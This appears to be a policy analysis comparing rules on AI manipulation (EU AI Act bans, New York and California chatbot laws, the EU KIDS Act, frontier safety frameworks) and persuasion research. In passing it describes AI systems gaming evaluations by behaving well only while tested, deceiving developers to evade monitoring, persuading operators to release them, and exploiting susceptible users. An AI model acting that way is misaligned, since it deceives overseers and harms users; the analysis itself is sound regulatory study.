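Current rules on AI manipulation regulate different things. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative practices based on their effects, New York's chatbot law regulates the features of a product, and the rules for developers of the most capable models concern what a model is able to do. If a chatbot's flattery led a widower to spend his savings, the AI Act's ban might apply. New York's law, which the governor signed in October 2026, would not help him once the company had checked that he was an adult. The rules for developers would not cover him either, because they concern the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

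### The ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits a list of practices, the first two of which concern manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* reproduces the text of both bans and explains how the Commission interprets them. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, but they are the fullest official account of what the bans mean.

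Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may market, launch or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
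4. This causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission also wants a plausible causal link from the technique, through the changed behaviour, to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats that link as a separate condition.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A violation also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. But an authority does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

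The Commission reads "purposefully" loosely enough that the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, for instance when a system picks up manipulative techniques from its training data or learns them because they earn good ratings from people. For these examples, the Commission cites both the paper in which Carroll and colleagues set out their four axes and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Safety research has therefore already informed how officials read a law meant to protect fundamental rights. Under the Commission's reading, the ban could cover a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to exploit susceptible users although nobody asked it to.

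Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took appropriate precautions against significant harm. A companion app's lawyers would presumably argue that a few pleading messages are incidental, but that argument would be much weaker if the company had noticed the pattern in its own data and done nothing about it.

The Commission's account of manipulation is closer to Klenk's than to that of Susser and colleagues, because influence doesn't have to be hidden. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. However, it makes harm a condition, which neither Klenk nor Susser and colleagues would do. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It says the ban doesn't cover this chatbot because the discomfort is temporary and the smokers benefit.

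The Commission also counts as deceptive a behaviour that worries safety researchers, in which an AI system learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then returns to its old behaviour. The ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely. The people deceived are the evaluators, who may not be harmed themselves, but Article 5(1)(a) also counts harm to others, so on paper the ban could cover a system that manipulates its operators and endangers other people.

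The ban applies to providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use one professionally. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and deployers not to bypass them. The ban also covers free and open-source systems, because the Act's exemption for them does not extend to prohibited practices. Research and testing before a system reaches the market are exempt, so developers can still study manipulative techniques in the laboratory.

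### How much harm is significant?

The AI Act does not define significant harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and suggests that authorities consider the harm's severity and cumulative effects, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. Deaths, injuries and serious effects on health qualify as significant, but bruises and temporary discomfort do not.

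The number of victims matters in this test, but the Commission adds that the individual effects "should be always material and significant in each case". A chatbot that cost 100 million users one dollar each would therefore probably not meet the test, even though it did $100 million of damage. The chatbot in the earlier example, which cost each victim $1,000, is much more likely to meet it. An authority would still have to decide whether $1,000 is a significant loss, which presumably depends on who loses it.

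Under the guidelines, the ban covers some companion chatbots but not others. In one example, an app uses human-like emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which encourages "addiction-like behaviour" and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission counts this as psychological harm under the ban. The ban does not cover a second example, an app that uses human-like design to make people more engaged but doesn't otherwise manipulate them in a way that is likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

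The guidelines don't resolve how to treat an app that makes people dependent but does them no other harm, which matters a great deal for companion apps. In the first example, unhealthy dependence is a step towards something worse, while the second seems to treat it as a harm in itself.

The Commission excludes loneliness from the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b), reasoning that anyone can be lonely and that loneliness is not a social or economic situation in the required sense. A company that preys on lonely adults can still break Article 5(1)(a), but an authority then has to prove that the company's system impaired their decisions. Children are better protected because of their age. The Commission says a chatbot may breach Article 5(1)(b) if it simulates emotions, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and prolongs their use of it.

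Causation may be the hardest element to prove. Harm does not count if it results from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control, such as a user becoming depressed because of events in their private life. A company could use this exclusion to argue as OpenAI has about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. But the Commission's depression example concerns circumstances unknown to the provider, and a company would find it hard to plead ignorance of something a user had repeatedly told its chatbot.

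### Enforcement of the bans so far

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because these are the highest fines in the Act, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

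The EU's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office oversees systems whose provider also provides the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It also oversees systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, so a small companion app that runs on another company's model would normally face a national regulator. Many countries were slow to appoint one. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

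No one seems to have been fined for manipulation under Article 5 yet. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not companion apps.

The European Commission's review of the bans, published in May 2026, found little support for changing them. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need, largely because nobody had experience enforcing them. Responses to a public consultation, 547 in total, repeatedly mentioned AI companions and mental-support chatbots. The Commission answered that the existing bans may already cover such systems when they manipulate people harmfully, and that it would monitor these systems and collect more evidence.

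The review identified one likely gap, for AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Article 5(1)(a) did not cover these systems because they don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. New prohibitions on these systems took effect on 2 December 2026, and the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) does not require distorted behaviour or significant harm. The EU can evidently write a simpler ban when lawmakers agree that a practice is wrong in itself, but they are much less likely to agree that a chatbot expressing affection is wrong in itself.

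Some European policy specialists think companion apps need their own rules. In a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted that the EU had no legal framework specific to these apps. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, called existing regulation insufficient and made three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law.

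### New York's list of unsafe features

New York avoided the problem of proving harm by listing what a chatbot may not do. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), or S9051B, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and names twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions, or that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. The list also covers flattery, sycophancy, emotional appeals, personal opinions and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. In addition, a chatbot may not promote suicide or self-harm, encourage a user to keep secrets or withdraw from other people, or let the pursuit of engagement override its safety guardrails.

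The law applies even if nobody has been injured. Sending a child in New York the "I need you!" plea that De Freitas and colleagues tested would be unlawful on at least two counts, because the plea is an emotional appeal and suggests that the chatbot has feelings. But their more effective "one more thing" message contains no emotion, flattery or claim to a relationship, so it might well be lawful unless the attorney general uses the power to prohibit further features by regulation.

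The law applies to any generative AI system that holds a conversation and adapts its responses, including general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. It exempts customer service, technical help and similar uses, but a public-facing product is exempt only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. The duty falls on the "operator" that provides the chatbot to users, even if the operator uses another company's model.

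The law is meant to protect minors, but it also affects adults. An operator must withhold the twelve features from every user in New York until it has established by an approved method that the user is not a minor, and ticking a box marked "over 18" is not enough. Adults who refuse the check therefore get the same restricted version as minors. Once an adult passes, S9051B doesn't limit how much the chatbot may flatter them or plead with them.

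Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also make a company give up its profits and destroy algorithms it trained on unlawfully obtained data. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to a provision in an earlier draft that allowed private lawsuits with punitive damages. The final text does not include that provision.

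Banning features has a drawback, because some of them are often harmless or useful. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), which also records that the law was signed on 28 October, gives two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" may be offering encouragement or prohibited flattery. The law also restricts the use of personal information from earlier sessions, so if a child's peanut allergy came up one day, the chatbot might not be allowed to mention it the next day when the child asks about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it.

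It is also unclear whether one stray sentence would violate the law, since the definition covers outputs "at any point" in an interaction. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, has called the law vague and raised free speech concerns under the First Amendment.

New York already had a weaker law that also protects adults. Since November 2025, it has required companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, and to refer them to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. The law does not stop companies from designing chatbots that people find hard to leave.

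### The EU KIDS Act and California's chatbot laws

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a more direct rule on dependence. Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act would require providers of chatbots that minors can access to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The rule would cover both companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. It would apply wherever dependence is likely, without requiring proof that the dependence led to further harm.

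Like New York's law, the proposal restricts a chatbot's memory. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it, which would probably permit the warning about peanuts. Providers would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small companies, keep monitoring them afterwards. If a chatbot is built into a social network or a game, the platform could not switch it on automatically or encourage minors to use it.

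Roeingh doubts that providers can apply the test reliably. A companion might tell a lonely child that it missed them, promise always to be there, and suggest coming back to talk when other people don't understand. Each message looks harmless, but months of them may leave the child dependent. A provider would have to predict this before release, and the same design could affect a child of 10 and a teenager of 17 quite differently. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models. A provider would be responsible for a companion's clingy behaviour, but the article would not expressly require the provider to disclose or change the training rewards that produced that behaviour.

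The proposed KIDS Act would not keep children away from chatbots either. Galissaire (2026) points out in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that the proposal sets a minimum age for social media but takes a different approach to AI. In a YouGov survey that Galissaire describes, 14 per cent of the French 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. The Act will not protect these children until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and the negotiators may still change Article 14.

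California's more modest SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

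SB 243 does not prohibit emotional appeals. An early draft would have required operators to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that requirement. A newer California law, SB 1119, goes further. According to Brinsa, it generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful chatbot behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits. A company can therefore defend itself in California by showing that it followed a sensible process, but this may not be enough in New York if its chatbot produced a forbidden sentence.

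### Manipulation as a risk of the most capable models

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission includes "harmful manipulation" among these risks, along with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

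The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, such as an engineer who controls a power grid. It is not intended for cases like a single user who can't stop talking to a chatbot. Signatories have to test their models for the risk of such manipulation, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and add safeguards or hold a model back if it exceeds that level.

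OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still meet the duties in the Act itself. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

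Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds, called "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In September 2025 it introduced one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in certain high-stakes settings, so that it would be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale". Because the threshold measures what someone could do by deliberately misusing a model, a model that habitually flatters its users could still fall below it.

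OpenAI had moved the other way five months earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, and the company committed to releasing only models that rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion in 2024. The April 2025 version of the framework dropped persuasion and was limited to risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. It still has to assess manipulation under the European code, which it has signed.

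California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the largest AI models, leave manipulation off their lists of catastrophic risks. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

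SB 53 can still cover manipulation that is a means to one of those ends. A model that talks its operators into releasing it has escaped control, and a large enough fraud may count as theft by false pretences. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The blackout in the earlier example is a borderline case because the losses, though large enough, may not count as damage to property, and persuading an engineer to shut down a grid isn't obviously a cyberattack.

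### One dependent adult

| Rule | What it regulates | Who must comply | Harm that triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative and deceptive techniques | Providers and professional users | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Providers and professional users | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Enforceable since August 2026 |
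| New York S9051B | Twelve chatbot features | Operators serving New York users | None | In force from January 2027 |
| EU KIDS Act | Design of chatbots that minors can access | Providers | Likely emotional dependence | Proposal |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure, suicide procedures, safeguards for minors | Operators of companion chatbots | None, but private lawsuits need an injury | In force |
| EU code of practice | Manipulation risk of the most capable models | Companies that sign | Large-scale harm | Voluntary |
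| Google DeepMind's framework | A model's ability to manipulate | Google DeepMind | Harm at severe scale | Company policy |
| OpenAI's usage policies and Model Spec | Uses and behaviour of its models | OpenAI and its customers | No fixed level | Company policy |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk, with manipulation not listed | Developers of the largest models | Mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage | SB 53 in force; RAISE from January 2027 |

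Suppose an adult spends two hours every evening with a general-purpose chatbot that says it missed them, praises whatever they do and brings up their worries from the day before. After a year, they feel uneasy without it and have stopped seeing some of their friends. But they still go to work, have lost no money and have no condition a doctor would diagnose.

In the EU, Article 5(1)(b) does not apply, because loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities it covers, but Article 5(1)(a) might. An authority could argue that unhealthy dependence is a significant harm in itself, although the Commission's advice to read the bans narrowly counts against this. It could also argue that the same design is reasonably likely to harm other users. The ban applies to the system, so it doesn't matter that this user is unhurt if the company's own data show harm to others. Without such data, the case would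 probably fail. The KIDS Act would not protect an adult directly, although a company that did not separate adults from children might have to tone down its chatbot for everyone.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older European law, may fit better. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. It does not require significant harm, and the Commission says in its guidance that continuing to use a service counts as such a decision. A regulator would still need to show that the chatbot's affection was misleading or put undue pressure on the user, which is easier when the chatbot pleads with the user not to leave than when it is only friendly.

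New York's S9051B would forbid most of what this chatbot does, but only until the user proves their age. California's SB 243 could apply if the chatbot can sustain a relationship, but it would require little more than a disclosure the user doesn't need, and the user could not sue without an injury. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Google DeepMind's threshold are about far larger harms. The European code might be relevant if a model made millions of people dependent and somebody used that dependence to steer their beliefs, but dependence alone does not fit the code's description of manipulation.

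The commitment that most closely matches the case is a voluntary one from OpenAI. In October 2025, the company said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to the standard safety tests for its new models, without limiting this to children or to users who come to harm. No law requires OpenAI to keep running that test, so it could drop the test as freely as it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

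## Should regulation limit persuasive capability or the way systems are deployed?

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, while Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework. Google DeepMind chose a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do. OpenAI left persuasion to deployment rules, which govern how a company designs, offers or uses a system, regardless of what the model can do. Safety researchers tend to favour thresholds and ethics researchers tend to favour deployment rules, though several people in this dispute do not fit that pattern.

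### The case for capability thresholds

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI from the safety side, called the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had counted persuasion among the best features of the first version because other laboratories' frameworks lacked it. He also thinks it is hopeless to guard only against dangers people can already describe in detail.

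One reason to act before release is that the harm may be hard to notice or undo. In Bostrom's scenario, a regulator who waits for evidence of damage is too late, because the machine has already persuaded someone to let it out. People may also fail to notice when ordinary persuasion misleads them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no relationship between how many false claims people had heard and whether they felt the other party had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Consumer regulators rely heavily on complaints, and people who don't know they were misled don't complain.

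A model can also influence people before anyone sells it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit it. Mythos 5 pressured a stranger during a government test. OpenAI prefers to address persuasion through usage rules, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe risks from developing and storing its most advanced models as well as from deploying them.

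Developers may produce persuasive models without trying to. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in an article on the VUB website that every improvement in language and reasoning makes AI better at understanding and influencing people. If so, a law that covers only products designed to persuade would miss most persuasive models.

### The case for deployment rules

Ginis also observes that a model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory can talk them into one. A cap on persuasive ability would take away both uses. Health campaigns are another example. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* tests AI-written messages meant to help smokers quit, and a model too weak to manipulate anyone would presumably also be bad at writing these messages. A deployment rule can allow the anti-smoking campaign and forbid a companion app from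 using the same skill to keep a lonely user online.

The second argument is about responsibility. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers want builders to answer for what they build, and a rule about products applies to a company for something it did. A capability threshold concerns what a model might do when someone uses it. In Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), Gaia Bernstein treats companion chatbots as a threat to public health, especially children's. Recalls suit this approach because a regulator can withdraw a harmful product without knowing the limits of the model inside it.

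OpenAI is an awkward ally for this camp. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that the company might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue, or one for its usage restrictions, instead of a core risk. An ethics researcher could welcome that in principle but still suspect that OpenAI moved persuasion to the category where its obligations were lightest.

Some people want rules on both persuasive capability and deployment. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, ask developers to run standard tests of persuasion risk and publish the scores before release. They also want social media platforms to look for coordinated fake accounts, and a United Nations-backed observatory to certify incidents. The signatories include Bostrom and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting the AI industry's claims. Şimşek (2026),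 in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, likewise concludes that no single measure is enough, and would reserve criminal law for narrow cases such as fraud, impersonation and electoral interference.

### Does tuning matter more than size?

A threshold is easiest to enforce if persuasive ability grows with model size, because regulators could then watch a few large developers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this relationship with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

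| Change to the system | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation to the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. That difference changed persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimated for a hundredfold increase in compute. Personalisation, which has alarmed people since Cambridge Analytica, added very little.

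The team trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

If that result holds up, a threshold based on computing power covers the wrong systems. Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly a thirteenth of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A threshold based on measured persuasion could still cover the tuned version, but only if someone tested it after tuning, and a person who tunes a small model at home is unlikely to submit it for testing. A deployment rule applies to a campaign consultancy or a companion app that tunes a small model, but, like a persuasion threshold,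 it does little about an anonymous operator.

The small model relied on a predictor to choose its replies, though, and that predictor was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. The whole system therefore included a large model and depended on a large company, which could have refused the job. For now, this suggests a fairly easy safeguard: companies that rent out fine-tuning could check what their customers are training a model to do. It will work less well as people replace the GPT-4o predictor with an open model of similar quality.

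Newer evidence also makes general capability look more important than the table suggests. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, conversations with chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points and the video by about 6. (The video failed to load in this experiment, so the researchers adjusted a figure from an earlier one.)

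An earlier experiment in a similar setting found an older Claude model no more persuasive than campaign material, and Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general ability explain the change. That is plausible, but the newer models also had newer post-training, and the experiments did not separate the two. The instruction to use facts and evidence, which worked best in the 2025 study, slightly helped Claude, Gemini and Grok here but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13. A regulator would do better to test each release than to infer its persuasiveness from its size or its instructions.

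In every conversation in the first experiment, the chatbots followed instructions to persuade people. OpenAI restricts using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, but its model did not enforce any such restriction in this experiment. Enforcement therefore depends on the company noticing how customers use its products.

### How AI beats professional persuaders

Until 2026 it was unclear whether AI could persuade people better than professionals could. In four experiments that year, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points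 further than the canvassers did.

The experimenters then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed how the AI would have replied at any point in their old conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results. But when the AI had to write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters did, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

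The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

A deployment rule could, in principle, remove most of the AI's advantage without changing the model. For example, a law might require a chatbot that canvasses voters to write short messages at human speed. Lawmakers would have to confine the rule to political or commercial persuasion, because it would work poorly for tutoring, where a student wants a long answer immediately. Even with these limits, the chatbot would be about as good as a coached champion, and a campaign could run a million copies of it.

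Accuracy is a better target for regulation. In the 2025 study, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less truthful. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, and 78 per cent otherwise. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of packing in more claims. If that is right, companies could probably improve accuracy without losing much legitimate persuasion. But in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded listeners about equally well, so companies have little commercial reason to do so.

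### Can anyone measure manipulation?

All of these experiments measure persuasion, which neither community objects to as such. Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It builds on a taxonomy whose co-authors include Daniel Susser, who defined manipulation as hidden influence, and Zachary Kenton, who defined it with AI safety in mind. The taxonomy is a small example of the two traditions agreeing on a usable account of manipulation.

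Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. The rest talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was not told to manipulate and was instructed not to deceive. The researchers recorded whether people changed their minds, and whether they would then sign a petition, seek advice or give up part of a bonus.

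In the policy studies, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model instructed to use them and 8.8 per cent of replies from the model without those instructions. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs and actions about equally often, and both did better than the cards on most measures. In exploratory analyses, appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less success. This fits the companion-app experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which "I need you!" kept people on the app for less time than "one more thing".

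The results raise problems for both kinds of rule. New York's list of forbidden features would remove a lot of guilt-tripping, which is worth doing if guilt-tripping is wrong in itself, but a chatbot could obey the list and remain just as influential. A threshold is difficult for a different reason, which is that no single score would describe a model like Gemini. It was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A developer would therefore need to test such a model in each setting where manipulation could do serious damage.

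Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success counts fair persuasion as well as manipulation. A threshold based on it would therefore flag an AI system that was an excellent financial adviser. They also left companionship and romance for later work, so the best available test of manipulation doesn't cover the products in most of the lawsuits.

### The dispute over elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland,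 with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, the shifts averaged around ten points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

David Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that the effect in the United States was "not a huge effect" but much larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and had agreed to talk to it (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas most voters would leave such a conversation.

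Sceptics had been saying since 2024 that the danger to elections was exaggerated. Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who found it "striking how little these tools have been used on a systematic basis" to disrupt that year's early elections. Clegg's employer had an interest in that conclusion, and little use is not the same as little effect. But there is better evidence on the sceptics' side:

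- Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, as Schroeder and colleagues concede. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its posts.
- A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which the smoking-cessation paper cites, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found AI and human communicators equally able to change attitudes and behaviour. Many of the AI systems in it were presumably much weaker than today's.
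- Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on research in which tailored messages and long conversations worked no better than one basic argument. In the 2025 *Levers* study, by contrast, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a static message.
- The effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

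A chatbot's effect on an election depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive it is. Suppose a million people vote, 20,000 of them have a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and 2 in 100 of those switch from the opponent to the campaign's candidate. Those 400 switches change the margin by 800 votes, or 0.08 percentage points, which would decide a very close election. The campaign could double that effect by using a model twice as persuasive or by reaching twice as many people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does across digital content, so a capability threshold may restrict the less important factor.

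Just Security replies that people were also wrongly reassured about social media. In 2004 the Pew Research Center found that the internet was not hurting democratic debate, and the damage took years to show. The warning against complacency is fair, but it would apply equally to any technology that turned out to be harmless.

Schroeder and colleagues argue more specifically that the experiments test the wrong thing. One operator could run a swarm of thousands of AI personas that join online communities, stay for months, and adjust to what works. People judge what is normal partly by what those around them seem to think, so an apparent majority could shift opinion even if no individual message was persuasive. The argument is plausible, and old botnets are a poor guide to what such swarms could do, since they mostly repeated a script. But Schroeder and colleagues describe a possible effect and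 do not show that a swarm has changed an election.

Long relationships raise a similar doubt. In nearly all of these experiments, strangers talked for a few minutes, whereas some people confide in the same chatbot every day. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. Regular contact might also renew an effect that would otherwise fade within months. Nobody has yet followed people for a year while their usual assistant leaned slightly towards one party, and an ethics board would probably not approve such an experiment.

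If swarms and long relationships are the main danger, much of the remedy lies in how systems are deployed. Platforms can look for coordinated accounts, and companies can disclose when someone has paid or instructed an assistant to take a side. Labelling text as AI-written seems to achieve little. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference even though nearly 95 per cent of those who saw it believed it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that disclosing whose side a chatbot is on would be more useful. However, the chatbot in that experiment was trying to correct misconceptions about economics, and suspicion of bias made people less willing to accept the correction.

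### Rules on what developers train for

Some measures apply to a model's training instead of its abilities or deployment. The most direct would regulate what developers reward. Williams and colleagues showed that rewarding a chatbot for approval can teach it to exploit susceptible users. The 2025 *Levers* study showed that selecting replies for persuasion makes open models more convincing but somewhat less accurate.

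An outright ban on such rewards would go too far. Companies use people's ratings to make chatbots helpful, and a public health agency might have good reason to train a model that gets smokers to quit. A ban on rewarding persuasion might also miss models that become persuasive by accident. The later GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the earlier one, but the study does not show that OpenAI intended this.

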